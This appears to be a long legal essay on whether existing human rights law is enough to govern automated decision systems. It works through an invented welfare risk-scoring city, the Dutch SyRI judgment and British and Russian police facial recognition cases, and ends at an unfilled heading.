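# Can Existing Human Rights Law Govern AI Without New Instruments?

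## How human rights law applies to an automated system

Human rights law consists of the treaties and constitutional provisions that limit what a government may do to people and oblige it to protect them. Main texts such as the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) and the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) predate modern computing and do not mention algorithms or artificial intelligence. Public authorities now use software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate and to match faces in the street against police lists. Banks use it to refuse loans, and ride-hailing companies use it to suspend drivers. People affected by many of these systems have challenged them under the existing rights to privacy, equality and a fair hearing, with mixed results.

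Few lawyers doubt that those rights apply to AI. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, starts from the position that existing treaties still apply, including in areas that the newer treaty on AI does not cover. It adds that the European Court of Human Rights has so far given only limited guidance. The dispute is over whether the existing rights are enough. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in 2023 that governments should work out how the existing framework applies and stop looking for alternatives, partly because they were unlikely to agree on new norms in the geopolitical climate of the time. (European governments adopted an AI treaty the following year.) Chatham House still thought that legislators or judges would have to adjust the right to privacy, and that detecting discrimination by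 AI might require new tools.

### Where the rights come from and who can enforce them

The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, which is most of the world. The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, monitors compliance by examining reports from governments. Lawyers call such a committee a treaty body. A person can complain to the Committee about a state, but only if that state has also ratified a separate Optional Protocol, and only after trying the national courts. The Committee then publishes its view of the complaint, but it cannot compel a government to act on that view.

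The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) has stronger enforcement. It binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be a victim of a violation can bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once the national courts have dealt with it. The defendant is always a state, and the judgment binds that state, but the Court cannot itself repeal a statute or switch off an automated system.

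The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they carry out EU law. Claimants normally invoke it before a national judge, who can refer a question of interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If a national rule conflicts with the court's answer, the judge must not apply that rule.

National courts enforce national constitutions, mostly against public authorities, and many can annul a statute or order an office to stop a practice. In many European countries, as Chatham House notes, international human rights law has constitutional or near-constitutional rank, so a national judge may apply the European Convention on Human Rights without waiting for the court in Strasbourg to rule. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property "without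 due process of law". Due process here means a person's right to know the case against them, to answer it and to have it decided fairly. European texts refer instead to a fair trial, an effective remedy or a duty to give reasons.

### An invented city

Suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 people. It combines its records on their income, debts, housing and water use, and uses software bought from a company to turn those records into a risk score for each claimant. A risk score is a number, computed from data about a person, that predicts behaviour and influences a decision. The city sends inspectors to the 500 people with the highest scores, and the inspectors find overpayments in 50 homes. They would have found 20 if the city had picked 500 names at random.

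### Privacy

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Judges assess a privacy claim in a fixed series of steps, and the claim succeeds if the government fails any step after the first.

The first step is to establish an interference. Article 8 covers the collection and processing of personal data, so the city has interfered with the privacy of all 10,000 claimants, including the 9,500 who never meet an inspector.

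The next test is legality, which requires an interference to be "in accordance with the law". According to the Council of Europe, this means that the measure must have a basis in domestic law, and that people must be able to find that law and foresee from it how and when the authorities might restrict their rights. The law must also contain safeguards against arbitrary use. Suppose the city relies on a clause in the welfare act that allows it to "verify entitlement". A claimant reading that clause would not guess that her water bill would feed a fraud model, and the clause does not specify how long the city may keep the scores or who checks them. The city would probably fail this test, but it is less certain how much detail a judge would require. The Council of Europe lists six minimum safeguards that the Strasbourg Court has set for intercepting communications in criminal investigations,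 including time limits and conditions for erasing data, but there is no such list for risk scores.

The government must also show a legitimate aim. Article 8 lists several, including the economic well-being of the country and the prevention of crime, and recovering overpaid benefits easily qualifies.

The last requirement is proportionality, which means the interference must go no further than the aim justifies. The Council of Europe describes this as a pressing social need, met by the least restrictive means. The city's system finds 30 extra overpayments but requires a linked file on 10,000 people. A judge would want to know whether a model using income records alone would have done nearly as well. Governments get some latitude, which the Court calls the margin of appreciation and which is wide in welfare policy. But the Court held in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) that a state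 claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance.

If the city fails the legality test, it can obtain a clearer law and restart the same model, but if it fails the proportionality test, it has to change the model or give it up. The Human Rights Committee applies much the same tests under the Covenant.

### Equality

In an equality claim, the claimant first shows a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic such as sex, race or national origin, and the authority then has to justify it. If the city's software adds points for a foreign birthplace, the discrimination is direct. The harder and more common problem is indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

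Suppose the software is not given claimants' birthplaces, but 2,000 of the claimants were born abroad and they receive 300 of the 500 visits. Their chance of a visit is then 15 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the other 8,000 claimants, who receive 200 visits. Data that seem innocent can produce such a gap because they act as proxies for a characteristic such as birthplace. The Council of Europe gives postal codes and spending habits as examples of proxies, along with shoe size, which can reveal a person's sex.

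The gap alone does not decide the case. The city will argue that the score reflects only the risk of overpayment, and judges can test that argument against the results of the visits. If inspectors found overpayments in 24 of the 300 homes of people born abroad (8 per cent) and in 26 of the other 200 (13 per cent), the score has been flagging people born abroad at a lower risk of overpayment than others, and the city's justification looks weak. The Strasbourg Court accepts only "very weighty reasons" for a difference in treatment based on a characteristic such as race, sex, nationality or disability.

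The usual obstacle for a claimant is proving discrimination. She knows that an inspector came to her door but cannot see the other 499 addresses. Chatham House points out that people discover discrimination by comparing their treatment with that of others, which a personalised decision prevents. Judges can shift the burden of proof to the authority when the facts lie wholly or largely within its exclusive knowledge. The Council of Europe considers that this would arguably be so where AI systems are involved.

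The sources also differ in scope. Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights. A later protocol contains a general ban, but only 20 states have ratified it. The US Constitution provides less protection against neutral rules. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose, so American challenges to such rules mostly rest on statutes.

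### Due process

If one of the 500 loses her benefit after an inspector reports that she has an undeclared partner, due process entitles her to notice of the decision and of the case against her, reasons she can understand, and a real chance to contest them before someone with the power to reverse the outcome. The inspector's visit alone might not trigger these protections in full, because Article 6 of the Convention, on fair trial, applies when a tribunal determines a person's civil rights and obligations or a criminal charge, and a visit does neither. Article 13 separately guarantees an effective remedy to people whose Convention rights an authority has violated.

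If she claims a right to know about the score, the city will answer that the score only selected her for a visit, and that an inspector and an official did the rest. On that account, she was not subject to an automated decision, meaning one that has a legal or similarly significant effect and is taken without meaningful human involvement. The Council of Europe takes a broader view of fairness in legal proceedings, under which a party should be aware of the system's role, its criteria and its possible impact on the outcome.

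The company that sold the software may object that its formula is a trade secret, and companies have property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, recommended that states not let trade secrets obstruct accountability. That recommendation is soft law, which does not legally bind states, so a judge still has to weigh the company's interests against those of the person affected.

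A claimant who wants access to data also has to request it formally. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), defendants complained that they could not search all the documents that prosecutors had processed with e-discovery software. The Strasbourg Court accepted that denying access to part of the data raised a fair-trial issue, but found no violation because the prosecutors did not know what the full collection contained either and the defendants had never formally sought a court order for access.

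If the woman wins, the city must send her a proper letter and make a new decision, but it can keep scoring the other 9,999 claimants as before.

### Why companies are harder to reach

The city is still bound by these duties when it buys its software, because it made the decisions. But the Convention places no direct obligations on a business that performs no public function. If a private landlord buys the same scores and uses them to turn tenants away, nobody can bring a case against the landlord at the European Court of Human Rights.

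One indirect route relies on the state's positive obligation to protect people's rights against others, including companies. The Strasbourg Court developed much of this doctrine in pollution cases such as *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), which concerned a waste-treatment plant near a family's home. A state can be responsible if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real risk and failed to take reasonable measures that could have reduced the harm. The rejected tenant would therefore sue her government for failing to regulate landlords. She would face a long case, since the Council of Europe accepts that states generally have wide discretion in choosing how to regulate business. That discretion narrows when the threat to rights is serious.

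An ordinary statute can bind the landlord directly, which gives her a much shorter legal route. Equality and data protection acts do this in many countries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, builds on the right to data protection in Article 8 of the EU Charter and applies to companies as well as public bodies.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. Their "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework combines the state's duty to protect human rights, the corporate responsibility to respect them, and access to remedies for victims. Companies should carry out due diligence, which means identifying how their business may harm people's rights and preventing or addressing that harm. A company should help repair harm it causes or contributes to, but it need not itself remedy harm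 that is merely linked to its operations. The Principles are soft law, so a person harmed by a company cannot sue under them, though parliaments can write their contents into statutes.

### What counts as a new instrument

People who call for a new instrument on AI can mean any of three things:

- a new human right, such as a right to have a human being take certain decisions
- a new treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI
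- a new ordinary statute about a technology, such as the EU's AI Act or a law on when the police may use facial recognition.

The treaty and the AI Act, both from 2024, were the two organisations' first legally binding instruments on AI, according to *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights.

Whether existing human rights law can govern AI without a new instrument may have a different answer for each of the three, mainly because of the legality test. When a court finds that the city had no adequate legal basis, it is applying a right from 1950, so no new right or treaty is needed. But the city does need a suitable new statute before it can resume.

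Judges sometimes derive a more specific right from an older one, as they have derived control over personal data from privacy. Such a right may be new in content, but it does not count as a new instrument because no government had to adopt it. The General Data Protection Regulation is only partly technology-specific. Most of it covers personal data of every kind, including paper files, but one article deals specifically with automated decisions. A claimant who wins under the Regulation has relied on a technology-specific rule only if they won under that article.

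### Four questions for every case

Court rulings on automated systems are easy to overread, since a headline about a "banned algorithm" may describe a judgment about a missing clause in a statute. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Which right did the work?
2. What changed in the system?
3. What stayed as it was?
4. Did anyone need a technology-specific law, either to win the case or to go on using the system afterwards?

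Suppose the claimants defeat the invented city on the legality test, relying on their right to privacy. The inspections stop, but the company's formula remains secret and no judge has examined the gap between 15 and 2.5 per cent. The claimants won without a law about risk scores, though the city must have a clearer legal basis before it can resume the inspections.

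## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch government once ran a system much like the invented city's. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), linked government files on people and flagged some of them for fraud investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to privacy. Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, called this one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

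### How SyRI flagged people

Dutch agencies were linking files long before SyRI had its own rules. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes a 2005 project that used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities. In January 2014 SyRI gained a legal basis in section 65 of the SUWI Act, a statute on the agencies responsible for work and income, and a decree set out the details.

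The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and civic integration duties. A risk report arose in several steps:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. They had to specify the data, the risk model and its indicators, meaning the facts that would count as signs of fraud.
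2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Software awarded points for each indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and picked out every case that reached a fixed threshold.
4. The foundation decoded those cases and sent them to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate, where staff checked for errors and made the final selection.
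5. The minister issued a risk report, which marked a person or company as worth investigating.

One indicator mentioned in the legislative history is that two benefit recipients live together but are registered at different addresses. A report stayed in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but nobody had to tell the people concerned that SyRI had processed their data or that a report on them existed. They could ask to see the register.

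The government launched five SyRI projects after 2014, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. At the hearing, its lawyers confirmed that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

### Who sued, and what the state kept secret

A coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, brought the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Two well-known writers also sued, but the Hague District Court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete link between their lives and SyRI's data. Few people could have shown one, because the system notified nobody. The case could still proceed because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

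The state refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project, arguing that disclosure could lead citizens to adjust their behaviour. It had taken the same position in parliament. In June 2018 two members proposed a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis and to commission a technical audit. State secretary van Ark (2018) advised against it, adding that SyRI made no automatic decisions because an agency had to investigate any discrepancy first.

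In court, the claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not verify either description. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, they accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would allow it.

### The reasoning under Article 8

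Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court considered a risk report a significant intrusion even if no investigation followed. It did not decide whether such a report was an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation, because the answer would not affect its review under Article 8.

The Dutch court also left open whether the law was precise enough to pass the legality test, because the interference failed the next test anyway. The Strasbourg Court had done the same in *S. and Marper*.

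The judges agreed with the state about its aim. They accepted that social security fraud cost €153 million and welfare fraud between €500 million and €1 billion, figures the claimants had not contested, and that fraud on this scale created a pressing social need. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges replied that Article 8 did not require the government to show beforehand that SyRI worked.

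The state lost on proportionality because the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. To assess that balance, the judges read Article 8 in light of three general principles of EU data protection law: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose they were collected for) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). They also held that the state bore the "special responsibility" described in *S. and Marper*, although the Netherlands had not claimed to be a pioneer.

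The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body examined the combined file before the minister approved a project. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole before the General Data Protection Regulation applied, but had not done a separate assessment for any of the five projects.

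### Secrecy as a ground for the violation

The legislation contained no information about which facts pointed to fraud, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The Hague District Court concluded that a person with a risk report could therefore hardly defend herself against it, and that someone whose data passed through without a report could not know whether the agencies had processed it on correct grounds. The court also found that nobody could check the model for discriminatory effects. The state pointed to the staff who reviewed the software's hits, but the judges considered that insufficient because the way the staff made the final selection was also secret.

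The judges objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so their ruling did not require governments to publish their fraud models. On that reasoning, a statute that let an independent body inspect the model in confidence might have been enough, and would also have addressed the state's concern that fraudsters would adapt. The judges also considered the secrecy in combination with the amount of data. The state cited earlier Dutch rulings that had accepted file linking, but the judges distinguished them because they involved a limited set of data and risk profiles justified by objective criteria.

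Even so, the ruling made the government bear the consequences of keeping the model secret. The claimants did not have to prove that the model was inaccurate or biased, which they could not have done without seeing it. It was enough that the legislation gave nobody a way to verify that the intrusion was proportionate.

Yet the judges refused the claimants' request to see the models from two projects. They said that a separate administrative procedure was available and that the violation did not itself create a duty to disclose.

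### What the court left undecided

The claimants also invoked the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, in Articles 6 and 13 of the Convention, and several provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation. The Hague District Court did not examine these claims because it had already found a violation of Article 8. The judgment therefore does not establish a due process right to see a risk score, although much of its reasoning concerns a person's inability to contest one.

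On discrimination, the claimants argued that checking only poor neighbourhoods produces more findings of fraud there, which then seem to justify further checks. The judges answered that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But they saw a risk that the system would inadvertently draw biased connections, for instance from people's poverty or migrant origins, and held that the legislation gave no way to tell whether the government had neutralised that risk. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. A different Dutch court did find indirect discrimination in a later case about checks on student grants.

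### Whether the court banned welfare algorithms

The Hague District Court declared that section 65 and the accompanying chapter of the decree had no binding effect. It held that risk profiles were not contrary to Article 8 as such, that the government should use new technology against fraud, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument for doing so. It rejected a claim to have all the data destroyed as too general, and it upheld section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange data to combat fraud. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* therefore describes the ruling too broadly in saying that the government must stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for social security fraud.

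The judges ruled against the SyRI legislation only as it stood, so parliament remained free to pass a better version. Without a valid legal basis, the government could not run the system, so "banned" is nearly accurate as a description of the practical result.

### What followed

The government did not appeal. In April 2020 the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2020), the social affairs ministry, told parliament that no SyRI projects were running and that it would not consider new requests. One reason for not appealing was that SyRI had not proved effective. According to Privacy First, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using it in 2019, under pressure from the lawsuit. The state secretary still wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards.

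Two years later the ministry dropped that plan. In a letter from the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2022), ministers wrote that the agencies that had used SyRI saw no need for a new risk model, and that nobody had adequately shown what one would add. They also disclosed that SyRI's data processing had never led to further investigation or enforcement by the participating agencies, and that all the data had since been destroyed. The claimants' complaint about results therefore turned out to be well founded, although it had failed in court, where the judges accepted the need for SyRI without evidence that it worked.

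The neighbourhood projects went on without SyRI. In 2022 reporters obtained project documents showing that agencies were still combining data on residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods (Lighthouse Reports, *The Algorithm Addiction*). The lists of risk indicators included having a baby as a single mother on welfare and having a partner abroad. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authorities used to flag addresses. The reporters identified it as the algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A leader of one of the groups that had sued over SyRI said the old practices had continued.

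The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2023) confirmed that these projects rested on section 64. The judges in The Hague had found nothing wrong with that section on its own, but they had not reviewed what agencies might later do under it. In November 2023 ministers announced that the agencies would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had completed a fresh privacy assessment. The ministers allowed existing projects to continue, although Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* describes the announcement as a halt to all of them.

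A year later those had finished too, according to *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), a letter from van Hijum, the social affairs minister. No new ones would start while the agencies worked on the recommendations of an outside review, which had found that they had no way to monitor whether their criteria unjustifiably over-represented certain groups. Nearly five years after the judgment, the agencies still could not properly assess the risk of indirect discrimination that had troubled the judges.

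### The 2024 data-sharing act

The Netherlands has since adopted a broader data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch). Critics called the bill "Super-SyRI", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, and *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken, 2021) described it as arguably more invasive than SyRI. Parliament amended the bill substantially before passing it in June 2024, so these criticisms do not necessarily apply to the final act.

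The act took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and complex care and safety cases (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). These do not include the teams behind the neighbourhood projects, so the act does not replace SyRI.

Several safeguards in Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) address the 2020 judgment. A partnership that analyses data automatically must give the public an accessible explanation of its patterns and indicators or other logic. It may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check. A human must review how a result came about before the partnership passes it on. The partnership must also commission periodic privacy audits and send the results to the data protection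 authority.

Independent review before processing begins is less assured. Each partnership has a committee that assesses whether new processing is lawful, but the participants appoint it and its job is to make proposals to them. The committee resembles the steering group that the judges found inadequate. The partnerships may also keep personal data for up to five years, and sometimes longer, compared with two under SyRI.

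The act could still cover welfare fraud, because it allows the government to add partnerships by decree to combat large-scale or systematic misuse of public funds. An amending act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024* (2024), links such a decree to a bill, and the government must withdraw the decree once the resulting law takes effect.

### The four questions

The claimants won under the right to privacy in Article 8 of the Convention. They succeeded on proportionality, with support from general principles of EU data protection law.

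SyRI lost its legal basis. The government abandoned the system and its plans for a successor, partly because SyRI had produced poor results.

The model remained secret, and agencies kept their power to exchange data under section 64. They went on profiling poor neighbourhoods for several years.

The claimants did not need a technology-specific law to challenge SyRI. The state already had one, section 65, which parliament had written specifically for the system, and the judges struck it down because its safeguards were weak. To restart SyRI, the government would have needed a new statute with more transparency or independent review, but not necessarily a different model. Failing on proportionality therefore need not force an authority to change its software, if the fault lies in the rules around it.

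## Police facial recognition in Britain and Russia

The judges in the SyRI case did not decide whether the legislation was precise enough to pass the legality test. That test was central to two leading British cases on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. South Wales Police failed the test in 2020, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, passed it in 2026. Between those decisions, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on proportionality grounds that Russia had violated the Convention by using facial recognition against a peaceful protester.

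### How the technology works

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes the Welsh system in detail, and the London one works in much the same way:

1. Officers compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. Most of the Welsh photographs came from custody records.
2. Software measures the facial features in each photograph and turns them into a set of numbers called a biometric template.
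3. A camera on a van or pole films everyone who comes within range, and the software makes a template of each face.
4. The software compares each new template with those on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score.
5. If a score reaches a preset threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether anyone should approach the person.
6. If there is no match, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template. The police keep the ordinary video for up to 31 days.

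A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 for several years and raised it to 0.64 in July 2024, according to the High Court in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

Longer watchlists also produce more false matches, because every extra photograph is another chance of a resemblance. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.6, the London software wrongly matched about one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people, but one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. The Welsh watchlists contained 400 to 800 people, while London's averaged about 15,500 in the eight months after September 2024.

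### Why South Wales Police lost

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that police cameras had scanned him twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. The system ran for eight hours on the shopping street and produced ten possible matches, two of which were false. Police made two arrests. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, nearly all of people it had no interest in.

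Bridges sued under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020.

The lack of a statute on facial recognition was not why the force lost. The judges who first heard the case had held that the police could rely on their common law powers to prevent and detect crime, and nobody disputed this on appeal. The Court of Appeal also accepted that a police force's own policies can count as law under the legality test if the force publishes them. This makes the test easier to satisfy than it was for the invented city, which needed a clearer statute.

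But the Welsh policies did not settle who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. One document listed suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, then added "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had tried the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. This described past practice but set no limit. The judges noted, for example, that no rule required reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

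They concluded that individual officers had "too much discretion" over both matters. They also hoped that any new rules would require the deletion of non-matches, which the existing policy merely described. They declined to draft the rules or to say whether these should be national or local.

The force also lost on data protection. British law required it to assess the risks to people's rights, and its assessment was inadequate because it assumed that the system complied with Article 8, which the judges found it did not. A better policy could therefore largely fix both problems.

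### The duty to look for bias

The third successful ground was the public sector equality duty, which required the force to find out more about its software. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard, in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty predates police use of live facial recognition. Bridges argued that the Welsh force had never properly checked its software for bias, but he did not allege that the software was biased.

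A police officer checked the facial recognition software for bias by reviewing 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5 per cent of the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European, and he saw no sign of bias. The Court of Appeal said such figures mean little without knowing the make-up of the whole crowd, which nobody knew because the software had deleted the data of everyone who had not triggered an alert.

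For example, suppose that everyone outside the officer's category made up 6 per cent of the crowd. With 1.5 per cent of the false alerts, they would have faced about a quarter of white people's risk. If they made up only 0.5 per cent of the crowd, they would have faced about three times white people's risk. The safeguard that protects passers-by also makes it impossible to check for bias from street deployments alone, so somebody has to test the software separately.

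The manufacturer would not release details of the photographs used to train the software to recognise faces because it considered them commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable, but held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the company's assurances. Having officers check every alert was not enough either, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

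The duty governs only how an authority reaches a decision, not the result. A police force must investigate the risk of bias and take the findings seriously, but a claimant who wants to stop a biased system has to rely on the separate prohibitions on discrimination.

### Half a million small intrusions

The judges did not need to consider proportionality after finding that the system failed the legality test, but they did, and the police won on that point. The two deployments had been public, short and aimed at particular people, and the effect on Bridges was at most that software had processed his face and discarded the result almost at once.

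His lawyers argued that the judges should also count everyone else who had walked past. The Court of Appeal answered that a negligible effect does not gain weight just because many people experience it, and that the balance was not "a question of simple multiplication". If that is right, the number of faces scanned hardly matters. But in a 2020 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights objected to facial recognition at protests partly because it intrudes on privacy "on a mass and indiscriminate scale".

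Bridges had complained about what two deployments did to him. The judges accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require weighing its effect on everyone, which left room for a different answer. They declared the use of the system unlawful but did not order the force to stop, because both sides had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed.

### A protester on the Moscow underground

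In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities in advance. Russia required notice from solo protesters only if they used a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

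In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Glukhin could not prove to the European Court of Human Rights that the police had used facial recognition to identify him. Russian law did not require the police to record its use, and they did not explain in their report how they had identified him. He claimed that officers had told him they had found him through the station's cameras, and the Russian government did not answer when the court asked about this. The judges therefore accepted his account, citing the speed of the identification and the government's reliance on a decree about cameras that detect "target persons". As in the SyRI case, official secrecy counted against the government.

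The judges unanimously found violations of the rights to privacy and freedom of expression. On privacy, they had "strong doubts" that Russian law passed the legality test, because it allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings and set no limits on whom they could target. But they based the privacy violation on proportionality. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and required "the highest level of justification" for live use. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, but his offence was minor and nobody had suggested that he endangered anyone. The judges added that using the technology to find peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting.

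Cocito (2024) interprets the ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* to mean that blanket police use of facial recognition to identify protesters violates rights unless there are detailed rules and adequate safeguards. The judges did call such rules essential, but Russia would probably have lost even with better rules, because the judges objected to any use of such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester. They left open whether facial recognition can be justified for other purposes, such as fighting terrorism or organised crime.

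The ruling had little practical force in Russia. The country had ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, and its government had stopped communicating with the European Court of Human Rights about the case in March of that year. The Court could still decide the case because the events predated Russia's departure. It ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, but did not order any change to the camera network. By 2022 Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition. Someone the cameras identify at a protest today cannot bring the same complaint to the Court. The ruling matters more for the countries that remain in the Convention, including Britain.

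### A mistaken match at London Bridge

In February 2024 Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injury. The officers doubted they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

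Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, sued in May 2024. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation after the police announced that they would use facial recognition there.

The police accepted that some of their policy was unclear, asked for a pause while they reviewed it, and published a new one on 11 September 2024. They also paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants withdrew their original claim and challenged the new policy instead, so no judge ruled on whether Thompson's treatment was lawful.

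Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the changes, but the timing makes this less clear. The police had decided on a review about ten weeks before the claim was issued, though three weeks after they stopped Thompson. The group says the new policy removed broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of wanted people. Narrower categories remain for victims of serious crime and for vulnerable people, whom officers can add when specific intelligence suggests they are nearby.

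### Why the new policy passed

The 2024 policy permits live facial recognition for three purposes:

- policing hotspots, which are either small areas with high or rising crime or places where missing people are likely to be
- protecting critical infrastructure, or public events where the police have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety
- finding someone eligible for a watchlist at a place where specific intelligence suggests that the person is likely to be.

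The purpose of a deployment determines who can go on the watchlist. In a crime hotspot, for instance, officers can look for people suspected of the kinds of offence associated with that place. A hotspot is 300 to 500 metres across and must rank in the top quarter of its local police area for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing, and must refuse if it would be disproportionate or if a less intrusive method would work.

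The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026. It held that breadth alone does not make a discretion unlawful. Under the legality test, rules must constrain the decision so that it does not depend in practice on "the will of those who apply it". The judges found that the limits on purpose, people and place worked together, with the proportionality check as a further safeguard. They noted that the claimants had not named a specific missing safeguard.

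The claimants did identify some weaknesses in the policy. It lets officers use "operational experience" to choose hotspots, which the claimants considered too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the knowledge of the whole force, not one officer's hunch. The claimants also pointed out that a person who commits crimes in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The police conceded that people in some categories, such as suspects in serious crimes and those wanted by the courts, don't need any connection to the location. The judges replied that adding such people to a list makes the scan no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. This reasoning doesn't account for the laboratory's finding that longer lists produce more false matches, although the number is small either way.

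The biggest dispute was over how much of London the hotspot rule covered. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, first estimated that the rule allowed the police to deploy cameras across 85 per cent of their area. He later reduced this to 62 per cent by considering only roads and paths. The police put the figure at 7.6 per cent. The 62 and 7.6 per cent figures do not appear to be comparable, because the police seem to have measured the usable parts of hotspots against the whole surface of London, including rivers and private buildings.

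The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because, in their view, the area a policy covers has no inherent link to its lawfulness. The legality test concerns how clear a rule is, so a clear rule covering most of a city could pass. Someone who thinks London has too many cameras therefore needs a different legal argument.

### What the claimants did not argue

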